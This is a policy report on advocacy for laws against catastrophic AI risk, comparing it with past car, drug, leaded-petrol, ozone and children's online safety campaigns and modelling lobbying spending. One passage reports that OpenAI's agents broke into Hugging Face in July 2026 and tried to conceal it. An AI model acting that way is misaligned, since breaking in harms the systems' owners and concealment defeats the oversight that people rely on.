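ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It wants governments to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

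ControlAI asks UK parliamentarians to sign its short *Campaign Statement*, which warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The MPs who signed made up about 7 percent of the House of Commons. Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July, so growth may have slowed.

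Personal meetings worked far better than mass emails. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to parliamentarians and journalists, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas it took fewer than two meetings to get one. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of meetings, because politicians who agree to meet are probably interested already, and some may have agreed because constituents had written to them. Much of the data also comes from ControlAI.

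Even so, 160 meetings in about a year and a half is fewer than ten a month, which a very small team can manage.

The signatures have led to some activity in Parliament. ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs supported it. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, this was the first proposal in the UK Parliament for binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. But it was a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

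The campaign has changed what Parliament discusses but not yet UK law. The government has maintained that existing rules are sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Because the government normally controls which bills pass, a backbencher gives up little by signing, and the signature doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Center for AI Policy's meetings with congressional staff in Washington similarly led to a few changes to draft bills but no law.

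### What the Hugging Face breach changed in Washington

An incident can persuade people whom years of argument did not, because advocates can point to something that has happened instead of a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. Hinton called it a "little Chernobyl".

The breach revived negotiations in the Senate. SBS News reported that the talks involved Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Maria Cantwell. Cruz said he hoped his committee could vote on legislation, particularly on catastrophic risk, but that it was still unclear whether the parties could agree. The focus on catastrophic risk was a noticeable change of emphasis for the senator behind the 2025 moratorium proposal, though his aim may be the same, since a federal safety law could also override state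 ones.

Two "kill switch" bills responded more directly to the breach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring developers of powerful models to keep the technical ability to shut them down, with a procedure for the government to order a shutdown. The breach helped put a requirement much like the one in the failed SB 1047 into a bipartisan federal bill.

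Senator Kennedy tried to pass a separate bill quickly by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it by objecting, as any senator can under that procedure. Substantive AI regulation remained stalled in the Senate when the House left for its election recess, according to NDTV Profit. President Trump was still resisting any slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

The breach seems to have affected how much Americans cared about AI more than what they thought of it. Navigator's measure of AI as a priority nearly doubled between August and October, but Coxon's warning and the election campaign also came during that period, so the breach may not explain the whole increase. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's October poll as in Pew's February poll, although the two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the comparison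 is rough.

### What limits this influence

The industry has experts too, and it controls most of the information about its own models. Businesses cited relatively little evidence in the comments to federal agencies that Tran and colleagues studied. But the same paper describes a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who particularly valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. For frontier models, much of that data exists only inside the companies. Outsiders can study it when a company allows them to, or when a law or subpoena forces the company to share it.

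Officials may listen to an expert without following the advice. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Public anger at the AI industry brings the advocates allies whose goals differ from their own. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres in November, according to Talking Points Memo. These measures might slow AI development a little by making it harder to add computing power, but companies can build in another state, and limits on construction do not require anyone to test a model. A legislator who opposes a local data centre and supports help for displaced workers can fairly claim to have responded to voters on AI without addressing catastrophic risk.

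Attention may also fade before Congress acts. Alarm about AI in 2023 led to hearings and polls but no federal safety law. An issue that rose from 7 to 21 percent of people's priorities in ten months could fall just as fast, especially now that the election is over.

Stronger warnings could make the issue more partisan. Pew found that 54 percent of voters who preferred Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 percent of those who preferred Republicans. Even with their new majorities in Congress, Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Sanders has announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but Republicans may find a ban harder to support than a requirement to keep an off switch.

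Short deadlines carry their own risk. If Congress does nothing and no disaster follows by the autumn of 2027, opponents of regulation will quote Hinton's "maybe a year" as a false alarm, even though he meant the time left to act, not the date of a catastrophe. Campaigns could also lose many of the people who now agree with them if they seem to demand a complete stop. In the CBS News poll, most Americans wanted AI slowed, but very few wanted it stopped completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

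## Outspent campaigns that won technology safety laws

Campaigners with little money have won safety laws against some of the richest industries in the United States, including cars, drugs and chemicals. One well-known theory predicts that such victories will be rare, and another offers an explanation of how they happen.

### Why large groups organise badly and sometimes win anyway

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to act on a common interest. A pollution rule might be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people and cost five companies $100 million each. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. But few people will spend a week campaigning for $10, especially when those who stay home get the same clean air. Olson called this free riding. Each company, by contrast, has $100 million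 at stake and only four others to coordinate with.

Olson thought large groups could overcome the problem mainly through compulsion or selective incentives, benefits that only members receive. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, judged this theory incomplete rather than wrong. American environmental groups offered members calendars and discounts, but they also relied on foundation grants, legal fees from lawsuits, and small gifts from people who cared about the cause.

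The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked who a policy burdens and who it benefits. He developed the idea most fully in a book he edited in 1980, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of that book, lists the four kinds of politics that result.

| | Many people benefit | A few groups benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics | Client politics |
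| **A few groups pay** | Entrepreneurial politics | Interest-group politics |

A law that makes a few frontier developers pay for everyone's safety fits the model of entrepreneurial politics. Such a law needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who makes the public care about an issue it normally ignores. Melnick describes how the consumer advocate Ralph Nader did this without organising consumers into a lobby. He labelled legislators' votes as for or against the consumer, newspapers repeated the labels, and challengers used them in elections. After he had roused voters a few times, some legislators worried that he might do it again.

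Wilson's scheme assumes that people know who will bear a policy's costs. DeLong mentions the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows. This is a problem for applying the scheme to AI. Safety tests would mainly burden developers, but a rule that slowed AI a great deal would also hurt everyone who would have used it, which could make the politics quite different.

### Ralph Nader and the 1966 car safety law

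The decisive events of the older campaigns all came before the 1995 disclosure law, so there are no lobbying totals for them comparable with today's. Other facts give a rough idea of each side's resources.

By the mid-1960s nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, and carmakers mostly blamed drivers. Crash researchers already knew that seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns would save lives. Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama had held hearings on car safety since 1956, but the main result was a 1964 law on cars the government bought.

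Nader, then a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He worked largely alone and advised Abraham Ribicoff's Senate subcommittee without pay. General Motors (GM), his main target, made $1.7 billion in profit in 1964.

The turning point was GM's blunder of hiring private detectives to look into Nader's personal life, for which its president apologised to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it, and President Johnson signed it in September, a little over nine months after the book came out and ten years after Roberts's first hearings.

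Some law would probably have passed without the scandal, since Johnson had already proposed one. But his bill only allowed the government to set safety standards, while the final act required it to. Carmakers escaped criminal penalties, and the first standards drew heavily on existing ones.

### Drug testing after thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on drug prices in December 1959. His main resource was his subcommittee, which could demand documents and question executives. The drug companies, their trade association and several senior colleagues opposed him. He wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked and, after three years, to license their patents to competitors. In June 1962 other senators' staff, administration officials and industry lawyers met without telling him and weakened his bill.

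A month later, *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. The drug had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Officials found 17 cases in the United States, where the company seeking approval had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for trials.

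Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously that October, less than three months after the story and almost three years after the first hearing. Drug companies now had to show through controlled studies that a new drug was effective, and they could not sell it until the agency approved it. They kept their patents, which had been central to Kefauver's original campaign.

Kelsey had protected Americans from thalidomide by using an older law that required proof that a drug was safe, not proof that it worked. The disaster helped Kefauver's bill mostly because the bill was ready when legislators wanted to pass something.

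### Leaded petrol

GM researchers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. More than a dozen workers at plants making it soon died of lead poisoning, and public health experts warned against putting it in fuel. Sales paused, but in 1926 a government-appointed committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists produced most of the research on the subject.

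Independent evidence grew slowly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The decisive change came from a law on other pollutants, the Clean Air Act of 1970. It required such large cuts in exhaust emissions that carmakers turned to catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins. This meant that GM, which had once owned half of the main lead additive company, needed unleaded fuel.

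Public-interest lawyers had far less money than the oil and lead companies, but they could use the courts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, founded in 1970 and at first dependent on large foundations, sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its delays. The EPA issued limits on lead in 1973. Lead companies then sued the EPA, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

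The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in 1982 but decided against it, and in 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the remaining lead by about 90 percent. A full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, about seventy years after the industry's victory in the 1920s. The companies had kept selling leaded fuel for decades and had been allowed to phase it out gradually. Small piston aircraft still burn it.

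### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, and producers disputed the theory for years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already available. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and progress stalled.

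British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The next year the main American industry group accepted the idea of international limits. In September 1987, 13 years after the first paper linking CFCs to ozone loss, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC use. Later agreements turned the cut into a phase-out. Producers got some exemptions, several years to adapt, and a new market for replacement chemicals.

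Scientists and environmental groups started the campaign long before the companies had anything to gain from it. Melnick cites research finding that American producers came to endorse the protocol once they realised it could bring them windfall profits, but he also points out that they joined late and that Congress later taxed the profits away. Officials mattered as well, since the EPA's Lee Thomas and the diplomat Richard Benedick argued for a strong treaty inside a generally anti-regulation administration.

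### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has had the same kind of public sympathy as these campaigns, but it is still not law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February 2022. Its central provision is a duty of care. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* explains that online platforms would have to design their features with reasonable care to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour.

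More than 200 organisations, from religious groups to parents whose children had died, joined the campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act, according to *Unflinching Hope*, an account by Fraser and Sunderland from the advocacy group Issue One. Meta and Alphabet led the opposition, according to NYU Stern's *Now Is the Time for Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety* (2024). The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024.

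Issue One calculated that six technology companies, including those two, spent $61.5 million on federal lobbying that year, though this total covers every subject they lobbied on. The campaign's known spending was far smaller. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024) reported that Issue One had begun running tens of thousands of dollars' worth of advertisements in Louisiana, the home state of House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise.

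Those two men decided whether the House would vote. Technology lobbyists told conservatives that the bill would censor anti-abortion speech and told Democrats that it would remove material supporting LGBTQ people. One of the most active lobbyists against it had run floor operations for Scalise. In December 2024, House leaders left the bill out of the year's last legislative package.

Money's role in that decision is less clear than campaigners claimed. Scalise had received $198,000 from the corporate PACs of Amazon, Google and Meta since 2011, or about $15,000 a year, which is a small sum for one of the most powerful members of Congress. The former aide's access probably mattered more than the donations. Scalise's office said he was addressing other members' concerns about free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has no obvious reason to protect Meta's profits, opposed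 the bill on similar grounds.

Both chambers have now passed versions of the bill, but never the same one. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for its own package, which leaves out the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package would instead require platforms to have reasonable policies for dealing with specified harms. Blumenthal and Blackburn said they would not support a bill without the stronger duty. A Senate committee approved their bill in August, but on 30 September Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent.

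KOSA has also become tied to AI legislation. Blackburn has been working with the White House on a deal that would combine children's safety rules with preemption of some state AI laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Issue One has accused Meta of trying to add legal immunity from child safety claims to the bill. Either addition could lead some supporters to abandon the bill.

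In early November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. By 30 November the full Senate had not voted on it. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to go through committee again, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). Blumenthal expects the bill to have a better chance under Democratic majorities, but Blackburn, who won the governorship of Tennessee, will no longer be in the Senate.

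The annual defence bill may carry a narrower measure that would make it easier for victims of online child abuse to sue platforms. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate's text included it.

The campaign has done better outside Congress. In August, Meta agreed to pay states up to about $17 billion and change its products for minors, though a court still had to approve the settlement. Meta then bought newspaper advertisements pressing competitors to adopt similar protections, according to CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans*. In November, the Australian government agreed on terms for a duty-of-care law with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, according to WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law*.

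### Conditions that may have helped

The table compares the five cases, with laws on catastrophic AI risk in the last row.

| Case | Visible harm | Scientific agreement | Substitute or remedy | Split within industry | Friendly official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety | Nearly 50,000 road deaths a year | High on crash protection | Safer designs existed | Little | Ribicoff |
| Drug testing | Birth defects, mostly abroad | High on thalidomide | Controlled trials | Little | Kefauver and Kelsey |
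| Leaded petrol | Mostly invisible after the 1920s | Grew from the 1960s | Unleaded fuel | Carmakers against lead companies | EPA staff |
| Ozone | A measured hole, few identifiable victims | High by 1987 | Ready for spray cans, still in development for other uses | Producers moved late | Thomas and Benedick |
| KOSA | Individual children, with the total disputed | Low on how much social media causes | Design changes | Apple and X supportive, Meta and Alphabet opposed | Senate sponsors, but House leaders blocked it in 2024 |
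| Catastrophic AI risk | Security breaches, but no catastrophe | Experts disagree on the probability | Tests and audits, with no proven way to control much more capable systems | Anthropic often in favour, OpenAI sometimes | Some governors and legislators, but Trump against a slowdown |

KOSA fairly clearly meets three of the five conditions: visible harm, a remedy, and a divided industry. X helped revise the bill's text in December 2024, and its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed it. Scientific agreement is the weakest part of the case. Sandro Galea, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences report on social media and children's mental health, told KFF Health News that "the science is crude and messy." The unsettled science made it easier for opponents to argue that the bill would do too much harm to free speech.

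KOSA also failed because two House leaders would not schedule a vote, even though it had won 91 votes in the Senate and President Biden had promised to sign it. Ribicoff and Kefauver had plenty of opponents, but once the scandals broke, no leader of either chamber was prepared to hold up their bills.

Success may also depend on how much a law threatens an industry's main business. Carmakers and refiners could still sell cars and petrol after the laws passed. In contrast, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst told Bloomberg Law that KOSA could reduce advertising revenue by weakening the features that keep young people online. By the same reasoning, AI developers would probably fight a ban on superintelligence much harder than an audit requirement, and the precedents are more favourable to campaigners who ask for audits.

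### How AI resembles these cases

AI most resembles the successful cases in that its industry is divided. Anthropic was supporting frontier safety laws well before any catastrophe, whereas the CFC makers held out for more than a decade. Wansley (2015) argued that supporters of public-interest regulation should sometimes "fight fire with fire" when powerful private groups oppose them. Melnick uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and businesses that profit from it. The phrase refers to Sunday closing laws, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because legal sellers had to close.

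Such alliances can also produce bad rules. In 1977 environmentalists joined eastern producers of high-sulphur coal to support requiring scrubbers, which clean power station smoke. Melnick cites research finding that the result was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. Advocates who write an AI law with a frontier developer's help should therefore check whether each clause would still make sense if the developer gained nothing from it. Melnick adds that the businesses are usually the junior partners and cannot sustain a policy for long after the believers lose influence.

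Corporate misconduct can also build support for a bill, as GM's use of detectives did. In November 2026, a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China, strengthened a bipartisan push to add chip export limits to the defence bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding some restrictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

The number of friendly officials is also growing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But none of its three co-chairs controls the House schedule, and the president can veto what Congress passes.

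### How AI differs

The catastrophe that advocates want to prevent has not happened. By the time Congress acted on cars and drugs, people had already died or suffered lasting injuries. Of the four older cases, ozone is the closest to AI, because governments agreed to large cuts mainly to avoid future harm. But Molina and Rowland had made a physical prediction, and within 11 years instruments found severe ozone loss, though its location and speed surprised scientists. No single measurement could settle how likely people are to lose control of AI.

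Thalidomide is a slightly more hopeful precedent. Most of its victims lived abroad, and Americans largely heard about a disaster that one official had averted. This suggests that legislators may respond to a near miss if they can see the harm that was avoided. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, but it had not led to a federal safety law by early December.

The main danger in waiting for a worse event is that it might be too large to learn from. Each car crash left the rest of the country able to pass a law, but an AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone release an engineered disease, might not. If advocates are right about that, the usual sequence of disaster and then reform would fail for the risks that most concern them. The 1976 ruling on lead shows that American law can sometimes treat a serious risk as sufficient grounds for action, although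 it interpreted one statute and gives no agency power over AI.

AI safety advocates may also have less time. The lead and ozone campaigns each took more than a decade from the first warnings by independent scientists. If a law on frontier AI took as long, it would govern systems very different from those its drafters had in mind.

The gains from a quick victory can also fade. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued, as Melnick describes it, that most regulatory laws come from brief periods of public anger, after which the regulator gradually gives in to the companies it oversees. The environmental laws of the 1970s held up better partly because they set strict deadlines and let citizens sue. Illinois's AI law does not let citizens sue, so its effect will depend heavily on whether the attorney general stays interested in enforcing it.

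### The losing campaigns missing from the list

These four laws are well known because they passed, and bills that die in committee are rarely written about, so the four cases cannot show how often outspent campaigns win. Melnick observes that attempts to build a coalition fail far more often than they succeed. Congress considered amendments to the Clean Air Act in nearly every session of the 1980s but did not pass them until 1990. The random sample of lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed is a much better guide to the odds.

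The table has the same problem, because reasons for a victory are easy to find once the result is known. Comparing a campaign with its own earlier defeats is a somewhat fairer test. In 1926 opponents of leaded petrol could already point to dead workers and expert warnings, but they lost. By 1973 they also had an agency with legal powers, independent research and carmakers who needed unleaded fuel. Kefauver had the same bill and the same allies in June 1962 as in October, and the main change was the thalidomide scandal. Visible harm can therefore be decisive, as it was for drugs, but the lead case suggests it is often not enough.

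KOSA is better known than most failed bills and at one stage had 91 votes in favor, so it is weak evidence about campaigns that never reach a vote. It may still become law. If the next Congress passes it in 2027, the campaign will have taken about five years, less than half as long as the campaign for the Montreal Protocol.

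## What the imbalance says about how neglected risk advocacy is

Seven large technology and AI companies spent at least 23 times as much on lobbying in 2025 as catastrophic-risk organisations did, if Anthropic counts as one of the companies. This gap combines two separate facts, that few people work on reducing the risk and that many work for companies that sometimes oppose them, so it does not prove that risk advocacy is neglected.

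A problem is neglected in the usual sense only when few people are already working on it, which matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. A Meta lobbyist doesn't use up a nonprofit's opportunities, though she can make each one harder to succeed at. Opposing money therefore changes what an added dollar can do, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, without making the cause less crowded.

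### A model of two sides competing

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of two sides spending money to win a prize. If advocates spend x and their opponents spend y, the advocates' chance of winning is x / (x + y), as in a lottery where each unit of money buys one ticket. The advocates' gain from spending one more unit is the derivative of that chance with respect to x, which is y / (x + y)².

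| Advocates spend | Opponents spend | Advocates' chance of winning | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.0083 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.0025 |

If the advocates stay at 10 units while their opponents go from 10 to 100, the gain from an added unit falls by two-thirds, from 2.5 percentage points to 0.83, just as one more ticket matters less in a lottery with 110 tickets than in one with 20. For the same spending of their own, advocates should therefore expect an added dollar to achieve less when they are heavily outspent than when the two sides are evenly matched.

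If the opponents stay at 100 and the advocates catch up with them, the gain falls again, to 0.25 points. This drop is due to crowding, since the advocates have already bought most of what money can buy and a later donor adds little.

Opposition can also make additional spending more useful. If advocates spend 10 units and their opponents spend 1, the advocates will probably win anyway, so another unit achieves no more than it would if their opponents spent 100.

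The two even fights in the table have the same ratio, but an added unit is worth ten times as much in the smaller one. A donor who knows only that one side outspends the other can't work out what a gift would achieve, because that also depends on how much each side spends.

The formula's result depends heavily on how much company lobbying is counted as opposition. Risk organisations spent about $2.5 million on lobbying in 2025, the middle of the estimated range, and companies spent about $6.3 million lobbying against catastrophic-risk measures. With these figures, the formula gives a gain of 8 percentage points per added million dollars. Counting all $81.9 million of the seven companies' lobbying as opposition reduces the gain to 1.1 points.

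The model is useful for comparing situations, but neither number is a credible forecast of a vote. Meng and Rode estimated that more than $700 million of lobbying changed the climate bill's chances by only 13 percentage points.

### Where the model fits badly

Each side in a legislative fight usually gets some of what it wants. In *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, Dickson and colleagues (2018) distinguish winner-take-all contests, where spending changes the chance of getting everything, from contests where each side gets a share. They argue that the two differ fundamentally in all but the simplest settings. California's SB 53 looks more like a share contest, since advocates got published safety plans but failed to get audits. An added dollar in such a fight might save one clause without affecting whether the bill passes.

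In the model, each side also has a 50 percent chance of winning if neither spends anything. Real legislatures mostly leave the law as it is, so advocates start well below 50 percent when they want a new federal law, and probably above it when they want to stop Congress from overriding state laws.

The result about crowding assumes that success depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, pointed out in 1989 that it might depend on the difference instead. In that case, an added unit is worth the same at 10 against 10 as at 100 against 100, because the difference is zero in both. No known study has tested which version fits AI legislation better.

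Finally, the table assumes that opponents don't react. According to *Strategically equivalent contests*, as one side in Tullock's model spends more, the other's best reply is at first to spend more too, and then to spend less.

If the opponents chose to spend 100 against the advocates' 10 because that maximized their expected profit, the prize must be worth 1,210 units to them. If the advocates then double their spending to 20, the opponents maximize their profit by raising theirs to about 136. The advocates' chance of winning rises from 9.1 percent to 12.9 percent, compared with 16.7 percent if the opponents had not responded, so the response cancels about half of the gain. As the advocates spent more, the opponents would keep raising their own spending until the two sides were level, and then start to cut back.

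Real companies may have more room to respond than this suggests. In other work, Dickson and colleagues discuss the "Tullock paradox", the observation that people often spend very little when they compete for things of enormous value, including when they lobby. A company that now spends far less than the model predicts could multiply its lobbying budget if it saw a bill as a serious threat.

### The case that advocacy needs much more money

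Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that donors should double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group. He wrote that the groups were skipping meetings with important politicians because they had too few staff, and that most had no video producer, event manager or campaign finance arm.

He also thought the groups' funding requests were too low. Experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages won't join an organisation that has money for only six or twelve months, so a group relying on short grants can't plan to hire them. Its leaders are also reluctant to request a sum large enough to reduce other groups' grants.

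Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. He acknowledged that the vast majority would have their jobs even if AI safety weren't an issue, because of copyright, electricity and privacy. But he argued that at least one of them would notice any safety bill, so advocates gain nothing by keeping quiet.

A 2026 essay, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, described the field as "flush with money, yet starving for advocacy." It reported that MATS, a research fellowship, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving, and that the research group FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, by contrast, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025.

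The essay overstated the contrast by giving that figure as the spending of the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported spending at least three times as much. The essay also found only three policy grants among 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025. A reader named several it had missed, including one to GovAI. The essay's author conceded that the search had been weak but replied that the missing groups were all charities.

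Giving to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group is less attractive than giving to a charity because only the charitable gift is tax-deductible. By the essay's calculation, a $1 million gift to a charity costs someone with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after the federal deduction. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only $659,000. A dollar given to the lobbying group must therefore do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity to be the better choice.

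The funder Coefficient Giving argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that AI safety and security research gets too little money for the size of the risk. That is a reason to give to the field, but not a reason to favour lobbying over research.

The best evidence that lobbying by risk advocates is neglected is how little the whole field spent on it in 2025, at most about $3.5 million. In Tullock's model, the next dollar is worth more when x, the field's own spending, is low. The case for neglect is much weaker in elections, where Public First raised $80 million and Leading the Future raised between $75 million and $140 million. With those sums, the formula gives a gain of about 0.3 points per added million, less than a twentieth of the figure for lobbying. The comparison is crude because the two contests have different prizes, but a donor looking for an uncrowded activity would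 have little reason to choose campaign advertising.

### The case that the movement is already rich and influential

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, thinks the risk movement has too much money. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires linked to effective altruism. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traces much of their money to a small group of donors.

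A billion dollars is a believable total for AI safety as a whole. Green-Lowe's former colleague guessed that the field spends about $800 million a year, but that only about $20 million pays for direct advocacy. Most of the rest goes to research and training, including technical work that AI companies use. Sacks's figure overstates the movement's political spending, much as a technology company's total lobbying budget overstates what it spends opposing safety rules.

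His claim that the movement manufactured the public's distrust doesn't fit the dates well. In July 2023, 72 percent of voters already wanted slower AI development, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had not yet registered to lobby and ARI spent only $23,000 that year. Famous scientists had warned the public by then, but their warnings cost almost nothing.

The critics have a stronger case about influence, because catastrophic-risk advocates have had a lot of it for a movement with so few lobbyists. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Washington, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and RAND staff helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. Three states have since passed frontier safety laws that catastrophic-risk organisations wanted.

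Some of this influence ended when Trump repealed Biden's order. Success on a small budget doesn't show that a larger one would be wasted. It could mean that the early opportunities were unusually good and are now gone, or that plenty of similar ones remain. The record since 2023 is too short to show which.

Sacks's deeper objection is to the advocacy's aims. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, he said in March 2026 that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models or to sell AI chips anywhere in the world, and he called this "excessively heavy-handed". Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, had called an earlier attack by Sacks "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

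Neglect is a reason to fund a cause only for people who think its success would be good. Someone who shares Sacks's view of the rules will want less advocacy for them, however little money it has. Much of the disagreement about funding is therefore about how dangerous AI is and whether the proposed laws would help.

### Whether people and credibility are now scarcer than money

After Public First raised $80 million, money may no longer be what limits advocates. Green-Lowe's former colleague had written in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that some people thought the real shortage was of skilled advocates whom funders could trust. A group that can't find suitable people to hire would gain little from a doubled budget.

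The evidence on hiring is thin and mixed. Green-Lowe took a year to build a team of ten, but he blamed an uncertain budget, which forced him to hire one or two people at a time and run the first interviews himself. A recruitment firm would have done most of that work for about 20 percent of each new employee's salary. One reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, with five or six years of lobbying experience in the United Kingdom, had seen only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. That suggests a shortage of jobs, which money could fix, although it is one person's experience in one country.

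Groups also differed in how much they needed money. In 2025 the AI Policy Network, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, PauseAI US and the Secure AI Project were looking for funds. The former colleague thought more money would matter less to the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which had already received large grants. By 2026 ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

With more money, an advocacy group can hire staff more easily than it can gain credibility. Green-Lowe's former colleague cited his estimate that a typical congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An office that gives an issue so little time will probably call someone it already knows, and a new organisation needs years to build that relationship.

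Building a public following also takes time. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety advocates worked mostly behind the scenes for too long, which left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populist politicians to fill. Events in 2026 partly support this. Voters became much more worried about AI, but the campaigns that organised them were often about data centres or jobs.

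A lack of good proposals is probably no longer the main problem. When the Center for AI Policy closed, the former colleague worried that no other advocacy group was drafting strong federal legislation. Since then, Congress has had the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the FRONTIER Act and two "kill switch" bills to consider, as well as three state laws it could copy.

The shortage of trusted people may help explain where the new money went. A super PAC can spend millions on advertising with a small staff, while a lobbying group needs experienced people for every meeting. If so, election spending became crowded in 2026, while lobbying remained roughly as neglected as before.

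### Whether more spending provokes retaliation

The AI policy analyst Anton Leicht has argued that badly timed advocacy can strengthen the opposition and make later attempts harder. If even California could not pass a fairly modest safety bill, he wrote, policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for such laws was weak. Green-Lowe replied that opposition appears whenever a serious bill does, so waiting only postpones it, and that advocates who warned of disaster for years without proposing a law would look insincere.

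On failed bills, events have favoured Green-Lowe. Three states passed frontier safety laws within two years of the veto of California's SB 1047.

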